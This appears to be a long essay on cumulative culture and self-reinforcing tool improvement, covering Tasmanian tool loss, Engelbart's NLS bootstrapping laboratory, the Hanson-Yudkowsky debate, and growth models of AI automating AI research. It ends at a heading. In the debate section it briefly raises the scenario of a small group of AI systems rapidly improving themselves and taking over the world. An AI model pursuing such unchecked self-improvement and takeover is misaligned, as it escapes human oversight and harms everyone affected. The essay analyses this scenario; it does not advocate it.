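The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet, a device that turns forwards but does not slip back. In this process, called cumulative culture, people copy each other's discoveries faithfully enough to preserve them until somebody improves them, so each generation can start where the last one stopped. Kepler, for example, could learn to use logarithms, printing and the telescope, though no one person could have invented all three in a lifetime.

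Societies can lose tools they have accumulated. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians were using about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) reports that one site had one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years.

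Henrich explains the losses with a model in which everyone in a group of N people tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few turn out better through luck or experiment. The average change in skill per generation is

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much copies vary, and ln N is the natural logarithm of the population. If α is 7 and β is 1, the skill improves only in a group of more than about 620 people. If the skill is a little harder to copy, so that α is 8, it takes about 1,670. A shrinking population would therefore lose its most difficult skills first and keep the simple ones. The formula also limits what population growth can do, because doubling the population adds the same small amount whether there are a thousand people or a million.

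Tests of this idea conflict. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. But *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a review, also led by Collard, in which more than two-thirds of the tests did not support the hypothesis. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicted complex toolkits better than population density did. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, add that population matters much less in the models when complexity is defined differently. Researchers also dispute whether Tasmanians gave up fishing or had never fished, since the old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals. Population probably matters for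 some skills in some places, but the effect is not general.

Henrich's model also assumes that learners know whom to copy. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) tested how much that matters in an online experiment with 3,450 people. Each person had to put six images into a hidden order by choosing two at a time to compare. The two swapped places if they were in the wrong order, and people earned more for using fewer comparisons. The first generation worked alone. Each later generation learned from up to three members of the one before, over twelve generations in all. Learners in only ten of the twenty populations could see how well their possible teachers had done.

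Many people found a simple method that compares every pair in a fixed sequence of fifteen steps. A few found a better one, in which they moved each new image back along the row until it stopped changing places, then returned to where they had left off. This sometimes needs only five comparisons, but it is harder to explain and remember, and only 13 percent of the first generation used it. It became the most common method in eight of the ten populations where learners could choose successful teachers, and more than half of the people in those populations' last two generations used it. The fixed sequence took over in nine of the ten populations where learners had no such choice. People working alone averaged 0.33 on a scale where 1 is the best possible score. In the last four generations, the average was 0.51 in populations with a choice of teacher and 0.43 in those without.

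In a follow-up, people practised alone for as many trials as four generations would have had combined. They did worse than the populations that could choose their teachers but better than those that could not, so copying without knowing whom to copy was less useful than practice. Thompson and colleagues also found that learners picked up the harder method mainly from demonstrations and less from written descriptions. Writing a skill down may therefore not be enough for a society to keep it.

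The experiment provides good evidence for the ratchet but little evidence about the feedback loop. People in the first generation had already found the better method, and later generations mostly preserved and spread it. Also, nobody could use a sorting method to invent better ones.

Tools can improve even when people's thinking does not. In a 2019 experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues asked chains of five people to make a wheel roll faster down a track by moving weights along its spokes. Each person saw the previous person's last attempts. The wheels got faster along the chain, but people's understanding of why did not improve. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that selectively copying successful solutions can be enough for cumulative improvement. A long record of better tools therefore does not prove that better thinking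 produced them, which is a problem for step 3.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that culture passes on some ways of thinking as well as the things people think about. Reading is the clearest example, since writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a reading instinct. Heyes extends the argument to understanding other people's minds and to imitation, which she thinks infants learn partly by watching adults copy them. If she is right, a society could improve its members' ability to learn, so that they spend less time learning new tools in each round of improvement. Many psychologists think that genes contribute more to these abilities than she allows, and even on her view, the improvements could take centuries to spread.

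### Did the tools lead or follow?

A sceptic could accept this history and still argue that growing populations, trade and institutions drove progress, while tools merely accompanied it. Merchants wanted arithmetic, navigators wanted charts, and kings paid for surveys. Tools alone certainly weren't enough. Indian mathematicians were calculating with positional numerals and zero by the seventh century, about a thousand years before Napier, and Korean printers used metal type before Gutenberg did. Dittmar's result for ports suggests that a press helped most where there was already trade. A research summary from CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, also concludes that the effects of printing depended heavily on how much printers competed.

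But demand can't explain how Napier made his table. He could not have calculated it by repeated subtraction without decimal numerals, or listed the logarithms of sines without the sines. Snellius needed geometry in the same way. At these points, the earlier tool was part of the method, so steps 2 and 3 hold. Trade, money and institutions seem to have determined when somebody made the next tool and whether anyone used it. Babbage, for example, had the numerals, the tables and the method of differences, but he ran out of money.

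Population may also be partly a result of tools. *Greater than the sum of its parts* describes a model in which contact between groups lets them combine their inventions, some of the combinations let the land support more people, and the larger population then accumulates more inventions. This is also a feedback loop, but farming tools such as ploughs and irrigation probably matter more to it than thinking tools such as logarithms. It gives a sceptic no reason to expect better thinking tools to compound on their own.

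### Were the rounds getting larger or quicker?

Over the very long run, tools did start to change faster. Stone handaxes kept much the same design for more than a million years. *The acheulean handaxe* reports that tools changed much faster after these handaxes disappeared, between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago. The paper reviews the competing explanations and finds none of them convincing. The speed-up is consistent with a feedback loop, but also with changes in the brain or in population size.

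Over the centuries for which there are good records, the pattern is uneven. William Oughtred put logarithms on a slide rule within about ten years of Napier's book, but more than two centuries passed between that book and the Scheutz engine. Progress in printing slowed more clearly. According to Dittmar, the price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, but the technology hardly changed over the next three hundred years. One estimate he cites has prices falling by only about another half in that time. The number of different merchants' manuals grew quickly at first, then by about 1 percent a year. Printers did not publish instructions for casting their own type until 1540. Cheap books no doubt helped people invent other things, but they did not make printing improve faster and faster.

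Choosing these cases in hindsight is also a problem. Anyone who starts from a successful tool and works backwards will find earlier tools behind it, but will miss the notations nobody adopted and the engines nobody finished. A fairer test would follow a group over time as its members used their own tools to build better ones, and would count the attempts that failed.

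## What did Engelbart's laboratory attempt, and what came of it?

The nearest thing to that test was the laboratory Douglas Engelbart led at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) from 1963 to 1977. Its members wrote software to help people think, did their own work with it, and used it to write the next version. Engelbart had published the plan in 1962, before he had the money for a laboratory, which shows that he intended this loop from the start.

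### A person and her tools as one system

Engelbart's plan treated a person and everything her culture hands down to her as a single system, which he called H-LAM/T, for Human, Language, Artifacts, Methodology and Training. In his example of an office memo, "memo" is a named concept, so it belongs to the language. Pencil and paper are artifacts. Planning, composing, copying and distributing the memo in a sensible order is a method, and the writer needs training in all of it. Engelbart expected the whole system to act more intelligently than the person could alone, though he did not expect better tools to raise anyone's native intelligence.

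He also expected one improvement to set off a chain of others. To explain how, he imagined a typewriter with a pen-like scanner attached. When the writer sweeps the scanner over a line of an old draft, the machine types that line again. At first this only saves some typing, but it also makes drafts easy to rearrange, so the writer can put down her thoughts in any order and sort them out later. It then becomes worth keeping files of notes for use in several pieces of work, which used to be too much trouble, and these files make still more complicated ways of working practical. Engelbart thought it would take a long time to exhaust the possibilities of this one machine.

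Anyone who has moved from a typewriter to a word processor will recognise at least the first few links in this chain. But Engelbart did not estimate how large the later gains would be, so they might shrink with each link.

### Programmers who improve programming

Engelbart wanted to start with computer programmers, partly for practical reasons. A programmer can work on a large, realistic problem alone. Code has an exact grammar, so a computer can help with it more easily than with an essay. Success is also easier to judge, because a program either works or doesn't. The reason that mattered most to the plan was that the researchers could use the tools they built in their own work. He called this feedback the plan's "basic regenerative feature". AI laboratories now use their coding assistants in much the same way.

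The first stage, activity A1, needed only four to six people, or a few groups of that size. Engelbart would tell them to get better at programming, specifically "the kind that you find you have to do in your research." They would begin with tools for writing and changing simple pieces of text and work up to tools for whole programs. He wanted the early tools built quickly and roughly, like scaffolding, because the group would probably discard some of its first ideas and a rough tool that works can help build the next one.

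Engelbart had earlier favoured controlled experiments, with trained subjects and careful records. By 1962 he had changed his mind, partly because he had come to value the feedback more highly. He now wanted only enough formal method to show when people had become more effective and which of two innovations was worth more. If the group was making headway, he expected its members to be obviously faster with the new tools at writing a program to a given specification, or at understanding and repairing an existing one. If no gains were obvious "after a year or so", the group should bring in more science.

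He also remarked that A1 "could probably spiral upwards indefinitely". Passing his test would not have supported this, because the test compares people with the tools to people without them. A group that became 30 percent faster in its first year and never improved again would pass every year. Testing whether the gains continued would have required comparing each new version of the tools with the previous one.

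Engelbart planned to replace A1 with two activities once it had succeeded. A2 would make tools for the researchers, and A3 would turn the results into practical systems for outsiders, starting with other programmers. The first general system would contain one set of tools for solving problems and another for extending the first set, so that its users could become toolmakers. Engelbart later called the strategy bootstrapping, meaning that people use the improvements they make to get better at making improvements.

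### What the laboratory built

Engelbart had trouble funding this work. Engelbart (1986) recalled that one agency turned him down in 1961 because it doubted he could find good enough programmers around Palo Alto. Early in 1963, he got a project from Licklider, who had written about the partnership between people and computers and now ran a computing office at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). But Licklider asked him to work through a shared computer in Santa Monica, more than 300 miles away, and the first year produced little. The small computer at the laboratory's end cost over $100,000 and had about 12 kilobytes of memory. After a crash, someone had to reload the program from paper tape. Then Bob Taylor, a psychologist at NASA, offered more money, which let the laboratory buy better equipment and start on its own system.

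The result was NLS, short for oN-Line System. It stored a document as an outline, and users could hide the details, rearrange the parts and follow links to other documents. Users pointed at the screen with a mouse, which the laboratory had invented while comparing pointing devices for NASA. The engineer Bill English built the first one from Engelbart's sketches, and it performed best in the tests. Many users also had a keyset, a row of five keys for the left hand. Pressing the first key typed *a*, the second typed *b*, and both together typed *c*. With practice, users could type short commands with one hand while keeping the other on the mouse.

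The programmers used NLS to build NLS. Engelbart's daughter Christina, in *A Lifetime Pursuit*, describes how they kept the program code in files with links to design documents, bug reports and requests for changes. A programmer fixing a bug could go from the report to the code, and from the code to the reasons it was written that way.

The laboratory also built Tree Meta, a tool for making compilers. A compiler translates a human-readable programming language into instructions for the machine, and writing one by hand was slow. With Tree Meta, a programmer described the grammar of a new language and how to translate each part, and Tree Meta produced the compiler. This made it practical for the team to invent small languages for particular jobs within NLS. They wrote Tree Meta in its own language, so they could use one version to produce the next. In this respect it came about as close as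 any thinking tool of the time to an editor that a programmer uses to write a better editor.

On 9 December 1968, Engelbart demonstrated NLS to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He sorted a shopping list into categories, followed links with the mouse, and worked on a shared document with a colleague at the laboratory, whose face appeared on the screen. Another colleague, Jeff Rulifson, explained how they had programmed the system. The audience stood to applaud.

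Engelbart had only about 18 people at that time, and most of the audience had never seen anything like NLS. His daughter, who was also his business partner for many years, credits the laboratory's record largely to everyone there working in the new way. Talented staff and unusually generous access to a computer could also explain it. A demonstration can't separate these from the feedback loop, because it shows what a team has made but not whether each part took less work than the last.

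### How the work ended

The laboratory kept growing after the demonstration and had about 45 people in 1976. NASA's support had ended by 1969, but ARPA and an Air Force research centre kept funding the laboratory until 1977. From 1974, more and more of this funding was for applications that other organisations had specified, and Engelbart writes that work on his own strategy "virtually stopped". The laboratory was also serving outside users over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In the terms of the 1962 plan, the laboratory continued with A3 but nearly gave up A2.

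SRI's management found the laboratory awkward as well. The institute's other science and engineering laboratories were loose groups of researchers who came together for one project and then moved on. Engelbart wanted to keep extending one large system for many years, as physicists do with an accelerator.

Some of his best people had already left. In 1971, Bill English moved to Xerox PARC, a new research centre a few miles away, and several colleagues followed. Many of the younger programmers wanted small computers for individual users, while Engelbart still believed in large shared ones. Researchers at PARC completed the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse, in 1973. Apple brought a similar design to the public with the Macintosh in 1984.

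In 1977, SRI sold the commercial rights to NLS to Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare renamed the system Augment, sold it as office software, and cut Engelbart's work on how organisations could improve themselves. Engelbart called the end of the laboratory its "great collapse". He said he had never understood it, but he suspected that he, his staff, SRI and the funders had held very different ideas of what such systems were for.

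### The A, B and C levels

In the early 1990s, Engelbart restated bootstrapping as advice for organisations and divided their work into three levels, A, B and C. In a hospital, for example, A work is treating patients. B work improves A work, as when a team introduces electronic records that warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations. C work improves B work. Projects like this one might take three years if every team has to choose software and train nurses from scratch. By creating a permanent trial ward and a training group, the hospital could complete the next project in one year.

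Engelbart thought that organisations neglected C work. He also thought competitors could share it, because two rival hospitals have much the same trouble introducing new systems and can compare notes without revealing anything important.

The three levels do not guarantee compound returns, although his daughter writes that investing in improvement this way promises them. After setting up the trial ward, the hospital can complete three projects in the time one used to take. If each project is worth about as much as before, the hospital improves three times as fast, but at a steady pace. For the gains to compound, C work also has to improve C work. The staff of the trial ward would have to get better at designing trial wards, for instance, and each redesign would have to bring at least as large a percentage gain as the last. This is why Engelbart wanted the people who did C work to be the first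 users of whatever they produced.

### A perfect storm that did not come

In November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the laboratory on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and goes on improving its tools until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

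The next day, in "Engelbart as UberTool?", Hanson wrote that Engelbart had come closest to trying it of anyone he knew of, although Engelbart never expected to take over the world. Hanson thought the conditions were about as good as possible. Engelbart had chosen the most powerful invention of the century, had foreseen in detail what its tools would look like, and had led a skilled team for years. Yet the team came nowhere near displacing anyone, and Hanson saw no sign that its tools had made it radically productive, even at improving tools.

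Hanson's explanation was that a good tool depends on a few big ideas and thousands of small ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who make and use such tools. He doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Some people worry that a small group of AI systems could rapidly improve themselves and take over the world. Based on the same reasoning, Hanson asked why that was any more likely than UberTool.

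Yudkowsky replied two weeks later in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He agreed that Engelbart could not have pulled far ahead of the rest of the world, but he blamed the kind of tool more than the size of the team. In his view, most of the work of thinking happens in brain processes that people can't observe, and Engelbart's tools helped only with the visible part. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the effort of writing goes into struggling with a typewriter, a machine that he expected to make writers 20 percent more productive would make them only 2 percent more productive. Writers would still have to come up with good arguments, which they may do away from the machine.

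This is a version of the problem with the accountant's tax program. Yudkowsky was interested only in what he called reinvestable improvement, which goes into better tools for making tools, and he thought most gains in office work didn't qualify. In an earlier post, he described a compiler that can make any program run faster, including itself. Suppose it becomes 20 percent faster the first time it works on itself, and uses the time saved to find further improvements. It might then reach 24 percent, then 24.8 percent, but it would never pass 25 percent, because each gain is only one fifth the size of the last. By contrast, he wrote, a mouse that raised its user's IQ by one point at every click might have been a serious matter, because the user would get better at every part of inventing the next mouse.

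Yudkowsky also argued that a small group relies heavily on progress made outside it. Engelbart's laboratory bought its computers and electricity, so it could not use its own tools to improve either of them. If a group produces only 1 percent of the progress it relies on, making its own work 50 percent more productive speeds up its progress by only half a percent. This is close to Hanson's point about large communities, but Yudkowsky thought a machine able to do the work of the outside engineers could escape the limit. He did not think Engelbart would have escaped it even with his own chip factory and power station.

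### Does the brain have to change?

Hanson had commented on an earlier post by Yudkowsky, asking whether he really believed that modern computer tools made an office worker only 10 percent more productive than one in 1950, even at making computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that the figure was a generous guess at how much the tools increased intelligence. He accepted that computers make people far better at particular tasks, such as difficult integrals. But he doubted that computer science would be much less advanced without the mouse, since some programmers still strongly preferred Emacs, a text editor controlled mostly from the keyboard.

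Hanson's other objection was stronger. He pointed out that many important inventions let people deliberately change things they could not change before, and he asked why only changes to the mind's own design should count as recursive. The history of calculation supports him. Decimal numerals did not change the brain, but Napier could not have made his table of logarithms without them. So the feedback from a tool is not necessarily weak just because the tool leaves the brain unchanged. Its strength depends on how much of the work of toolmaking the tool speeds up. Yudkowsky guessed that Engelbart's tools sped up very little of it, but his percentages were only illustrations, and he acknowledged that he was reading between the lines of a single paper.

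It was still a reasonable guess. One reader observed that editors help people build better editors. Another replied that they don't help much, because a better editor needs better concepts, and any moderately good editor will do for typing them in. Tree Meta was probably more useful in this respect than the mouse. It changed which languages it was practical for the programmers to create, and a language affects how people think about a program as well as how fast they type it.

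Other readers thought Engelbart had succeeded, if the whole industry counted. One argued that the internet and modern computers were the UberTool, and that nobody could lay out the two billion transistors of a new chip without using the previous generation of chips. Yudkowsky replied that human progress already looks explosive compared with the rest of nature, but that he was asking whether one project could progress very fast compared with the rest of humanity. For judging whether thinking tools compound, the progress of the whole industry matters more than whether one laboratory can beat everybody else.

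Later in the debate, Yudkowsky guessed that the chip company Intel would hardly slow down if its engineers had to use ten-year-old computers. A reader who had worked there disagreed. He estimated that chip design time depended almost directly on computing power, because the work relied heavily on simulation. Yudkowsky said he had not known this. The reader also thought that shrinking the transistors required many physical experiments, most of which faster computers would not speed up. This is one man's recollection, but in his account better computers helped engineers design new chips much more than Yudkowsky had assumed, and the need for physical experiments limited the gain.

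### Which explanation fits best?

Lost funding is the simplest explanation, but Hanson's claim that Engelbart lost most of his money in the early 1970s does not fit well with Engelbart's own dates. His staff more than doubled between 1969 and 1976, and he had about ten years of support before the work changed direction in 1974. That change explains why the loop stopped, but not why the laboratory hadn't already got far ahead of everyone else. Larger gains might have persuaded the funders to leave Engelbart alone, but they may just have wanted something else for their money.

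There may also have been too few rounds for anyone to notice compounding. If each round took three years, including the time to learn the new version, and made the team 20 percent better at making tools, the team would have improved by about 73 percent between 1965 and 1974. An outsider could easily have missed even a gain that large, because the staff was growing and computers were getting faster at the same time. The laboratory's record is therefore strong evidence against explosive growth but much weaker evidence against slow compounding. It is also evidence against Engelbart's hope that the gains would be obvious within about a year, unless they were obvious to the staff and nobody wrote them down.

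NLS was hard to learn, with its many commands and keyset codes. That is a good explanation for why few outsiders adopted it, but it explains less about the laboratory itself, where people used the system every day and could change whatever annoyed them. Still, as the staff grew, the laboratory always had newcomers to train, which must have lengthened each round of improvement.

The laboratory's ideas clearly spread. English and his colleagues took what they knew to PARC, where they had more money and newer machines. This spread is a poor result for UberTool, which needs to keep its advantage, but a good one for a society that wants better tools. It was far from complete, however. At a 1998 event, the forecaster Paul Saffo said that industry had still not worked out how to use some of Engelbart's thirty-year-old ideas (Engelbart and Ruilifson, 1999, *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence*).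 According to Karabeg (2014), in *Doug Engelbart's Unfinished Revolution*, Engelbart felt at the end of his life that people had understood and put into practice only 3.6 percent of his vision. The complaint was serious, though the figure can't be a real measurement. Companies copied the mouse and the links but mostly ignored bootstrapping.

Weak feedback is probably the main reason the laboratory had not pulled ahead by 1974, and the change in funding left it no chance to do so afterwards. This is a judgement from the general course of events. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had a yearly measure of the laboratory's productivity to argue from, and no such measure is well known, partly because Engelbart chose not to keep careful records at the start.

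The laboratory's files might make up for this, because the programmers kept their bug reports, change requests and code together. Stanford University and the Computer History Museum hold many of its papers. A historian could choose jobs of similar difficulty, such as adding a command or fixing a certain kind of fault, and work out how many hours each took in 1966, 1970 and 1974. If the feedback was weak, the hours should have fallen when the first tools arrived and then levelled off, even while funding was secure. If the funders interrupted a loop that was working well, the hours should have kept falling until 1974. Training records could show whether newcomers took longer to learn each version, and purchase records could show how many of the gains came with new machines from outside. The historian would also have to allow for practice, since a programmer who has fixed the same kind of fault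 for eight years will be quicker with any tool.

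## When does a feedback loop compound, and when does it level off?

If weak feedback held Engelbart's laboratory back, the simplest way to work out how strong the feedback needed to be is to use the feedback ratio, f. Suppose again that the programmer starts at 100 points and her first new editor adds 10. Each later editor adds f times as much as the one before.

- If f is 0.5, her ability approaches 120, as in the earlier example.
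- If f is 0.9, the gains are 10, 9, 8.1 and so on. Her ability approaches 200.
- If f is 1, every editor adds 10, so she has 200 points after 10 rounds and 300 after 20.
- If f is 1.1, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and so on. She has about 259 points after 10 rounds and 673 after 20.

When f is below 1, the gains add up to the first gain divided by (1 − f). If the first gain is 10 points, the total is T = 10 + 10f + 10f² and so on forever. Multiplying T by f gives the same sum without its first term, so T − fT = 10 and T = 10/(1 − f). When f is 0.9, the total gain is 10/0.1, or 100 points on top of the original 100. The formula also gives the 25 percent limit for Yudkowsky's imaginary compiler, which is 20/(1 − 0.2).

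A small change in f can greatly change the ceiling. Raising f from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the total gain from 100 points to 1,000. But it makes very little difference at first. After three rounds, the programmer has 127 points if f is 0.9, 130 if it is 1, and 133 if it is 1.1. No realistic test of programming ability could tell these apart, so three rounds in a laboratory like Engelbart's would not have shown whether its gains would compound.

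The ratio can also change. Suppose the gains are 10, then 10/2, then 10/3, then 10/4, and so on. Each is smaller than the last, so the ratio is always below 1, but it rises towards 1 and the total grows without limit. The growth is slow, and the programmer would need more than 12,000 editors to gain her first 100 points. Shrinking gains are therefore not enough to guarantee a limit. The total is guaranteed to level off if the ratio stays below some fixed number that is itself less than 1.

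### Steps that the tool does not speed up

A bottleneck can push the ratio down even when the tool keeps improving. Suppose the programmer takes ten months to make a new editor. She spends three of them typing and rearranging code, and seven deciding what the editor should do and watching people try it. A better editor speeds up only the typing and rearranging. If her next editor makes that work ten times faster, she finishes in 7.3 months, which is only 1.37 times faster overall. Even if that work took no time, she would still need seven months.

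If tools speed up only a share s of the work, they can speed up the whole job by at most a factor of 1/(1 − s). If s is 0.3, the limit is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers that work on several parts of a problem at once.

Now suppose that each new editor doubles typing speed. The programmer's rounds take 10 months, then 8.5, then 7.75, then about 7.4. Typing speed grows exponentially, but the feedback ratio for time saved is one half. Each doubling saves half as much time as the one before, because typing takes up less of the work each round.

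Speeding up more parts of the work raises this limit. If tools help with half of the work, the whole job can get at most 2 times faster. At 90 percent the limit is 10 times, and at 99 percent it is 100 times. Tree Meta probably raised the limit for Engelbart's programmers, because it helped them create new languages as well as write code in them. But people tend to build tools for the easiest parts first, so each further part is likely to be harder to speed up.

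Amdahl's formula assumes that nothing can make up for a slow step, which is often too strict. A programmer who can test her editor instantly may get away with planning it less carefully. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this in a model of AI research. The limit there is

(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ (sigma) measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. When σ is 0, this is Amdahl's formula. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses for AI research, automating 30 percent of the tasks could speed up research by a factor of at most 2.5 instead of 1.43. The limit is looser, but it is still a limit.

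### From separate rounds to continuous growth

In a whole society, somebody is finishing a new tool nearly every day. Economists therefore usually describe progress as continuous, and the simplest equation for a feedback loop is

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is ability and t is time, so dA/dt is the speed at which ability is rising at a given moment, for instance in points per year. The constant k sets the general pace. The exponent r describes the strength of the feedback: doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^r. The philosopher Toby Ord works through the possible values in a paper on AI systems that help to build better AI systems. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains, they give these kinds of growth:

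- With r equal to 0, ability rises at a constant speed, like the editors that add 10 points each.
- With r between 0 and 1, ability rises by more points every year but by a smaller and smaller percentage. If r is one half, for example, it eventually grows in proportion to the square of the time that has passed.
- With r equal to 1, growth is exponential.
- With r above 1, growth is faster than exponential, and ability reaches infinity on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity.

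If r is below 0, each gain makes the next one slower, but ability still has no ceiling. With r at −1, for example, ability grows in proportion to the square root of time. A constant feedback ratio below 1, by contrast, does produce a ceiling, and each round closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. When f is 0.5, the programmer starts 20 points below her limit and her first editor closes half of that gap. An r below 1 means only that percentage growth slows, so evidence of slowing percentage growth does not show that there is a limit.

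The equation can still be useful, even though infinite ability on a definite date is unrealistic. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The economist Michael Kremer later found a similar pattern over a much longer period, in which population grew faster when there were more people. He explained it by a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, and better technology supports more people. This loop seems to have worked for a very long time. The curve fitted well until the 1960s, when population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year. Growth has since fallen below 1 percent, mainly because people have fewer children, a change the equation doesn't include.

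Ord doubts that anybody who works on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. They expect the equation to fit for a while and then stop fitting. The same goes for exponential growth, which often turns out to be the beginning of an S-shaped curve. The usual equation for such a curve is

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where K is the ceiling. While A is small compared with K, the second term hardly matters. Suppose ability starts at 100 and the ceiling is 10,000, with k at 0.1 a year. After 20 years, ability is about 695, while exponential growth without a ceiling would have brought it to 739. After 50 years, the figures are about 6,000 and 14,800. After a century, ability has almost stopped rising at 9,955, while the exponential curve has passed two million. The same loop therefore compounds for decades and then levels off, and early measurements alone would give little sign of the ceiling.

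### Researchers, ideas and copies

The equation dA/dt = kA^r puts the whole feedback loop into one number. The economist Charles Jones separated some of the things behind it in 1995, in an equation that most later work on the subject uses:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A now stands for the level of technology, or in this case the quality of people's tools for thought. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive they are.

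The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. Two teams may make the same discovery, or one may have to wait for the other. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 74 percent faster.

The exponent β (beta), which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. It is unrelated to the β in Henrich's formula for Tasmania. If β were 0, doubling the level of technology would double the speed of progress, and growth would be exponential. With β at 0.6, doubling the level of technology raises the speed by only 32 percent, so percentage growth slows. In Tadepalli's example from AI research, people improved language models by removing duplicated text from the training data, but once they have removed it, they can't get the same gain again.

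If the number of researchers stays the same, r in the earlier equation is 1 − β, which is always below 1, so growth can't stay exponential. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to the growing number of researchers. In his equation, technology grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers in the long run. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.6, a research workforce that grows by 1 percent a year produces technology growth of about 1.33 percent a year. Once the workforce stops growing, technology's percentage growth rate starts to fall.

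AI could change this because people can copy a program. Ord describes a model in which AI systems do all the research and A is the efficiency with which they use computers. If they become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of them. The amount of research labour is then

L = CA

where C is the amount of computing power. Putting CA in place of L in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

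so r is 1 + λ − β. The new λ is there because better technology now also increases the number of researchers. If λ is larger than β, this outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, r is above 1, and growth is faster than exponential. With the same numbers as before, r is 1.2.

Papers about AI often use the letter r for a different quantity. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use it for the "returns to research effort", which is λ/β in Jones's symbols. In the example, this is 1.33 rather than 1.2. Both versions of r pass 1 when λ equals β, so they give the same condition for growth to speed up. But a reader who puts one paper's r into another paper's equation will get the wrong speed.

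The model with copies treats a large number of researchers as a substitute for better ones, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli objects that in models like this, enough first-year computing students would do better research than one of the most gifted people in the field. That is hard to believe, so the model may overestimate the value of copies. On the other hand, it leaves out Ord's point that AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

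Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises another problem with standard models, which infer the strength of the loop from past growth. In the past, the number of researchers rose slowly enough for institutions to find ways of dividing up the work. If the number of AI researchers rose a thousandfold in a few years, institutions might not know how to use them all at once. In Jones's terms, λ might fall, making the loop weaker than the models predict.

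### People who stay the same in number

People with better tools are somewhere between Jones's researchers and Ord's copies. A better editor does not turn one programmer into two, but it can let her do more in a day. One way to represent this is to give a fixed number of people, P, an effective labour that rises with the quality of their tools:

L = P × A^φ

The exponent φ (phi) measures how much better tools help people to make tools. If φ is 0, they do not help at all. If φ is 1, doubling the quality of the tools doubles what each person can do. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

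dA/dt = δP^λ A^(1 + λφ − β)

so r is 1 + λφ − β. This version for people with tools is an illustration and does not come from Jones or Ord, although Tadepalli uses the same algebra for computers that become more efficient at research. The values in the table are also only illustrative. They keep λ at 0.8 and β at 0.6, start ability at 100, and set the growth in the first instant at 10 points a year.

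| φ | Gain in each person's effective labour when A doubles | r | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.4 | 219 | 372 | 1,008 |
| 0.25 | 19% | 0.6 | 232 | 435 | 1,559 |
| 0.75 | 68% | 1 | 272 | 739 | 14,841 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.2 | 305 | 1,286 | infinite |

With φ at 0.25, people are over 50% more able after 50 years than they would be with tools that gave no help, but their percentage growth still slows. With φ at 0.75, the help from better tools exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and growth is exponential. In general, growth is exponential when φ equals β/λ, so the faster ideas get harder to find, the more the tools must help. When β is larger than λ, even tools that double everybody's labour each time they double in quality are not enough to keep growth exponential.

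The cases in the table also separate slowly. After ten years, ability has roughly doubled even when the tools don't help people make tools, because people still build on earlier ideas. An observer might easily credit this doubling to the feedback loop.

The equation keeps φ constant, which is a strong assumption because of bottlenecks. If tools speed up only 30 percent of tool-making, Amdahl's law limits effective labour to 1.43 times its original level, however good the tools become. Near that limit, φ is practically 0. To keep φ at 0.75 while tools become ten times better, effective labour has to rise 5.6 times, so the work that tools don't help with has to shrink to 18 percent of the original job, or to about 3 percent if tools become a hundred times better. People would therefore need to keep extending their tools to new parts of the work, including the parts they now think of as judgement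 and taste.

Tadepalli derives a similar result for AI research. In that model, research keeps accelerating only if AI systems both become more efficient at the tasks they already do and take over new tasks quickly enough. If they only become more efficient, the tasks left to humans limit the overall pace, and if they only take over new tasks, the same computers have to be divided among more and more tasks.

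This also helps explain why people can disagree about whether AI would be a new kind of tool. Better computer chips already help engineers design better chips, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. They think the difference is how much of the work AI systems would do in producing the next generation.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

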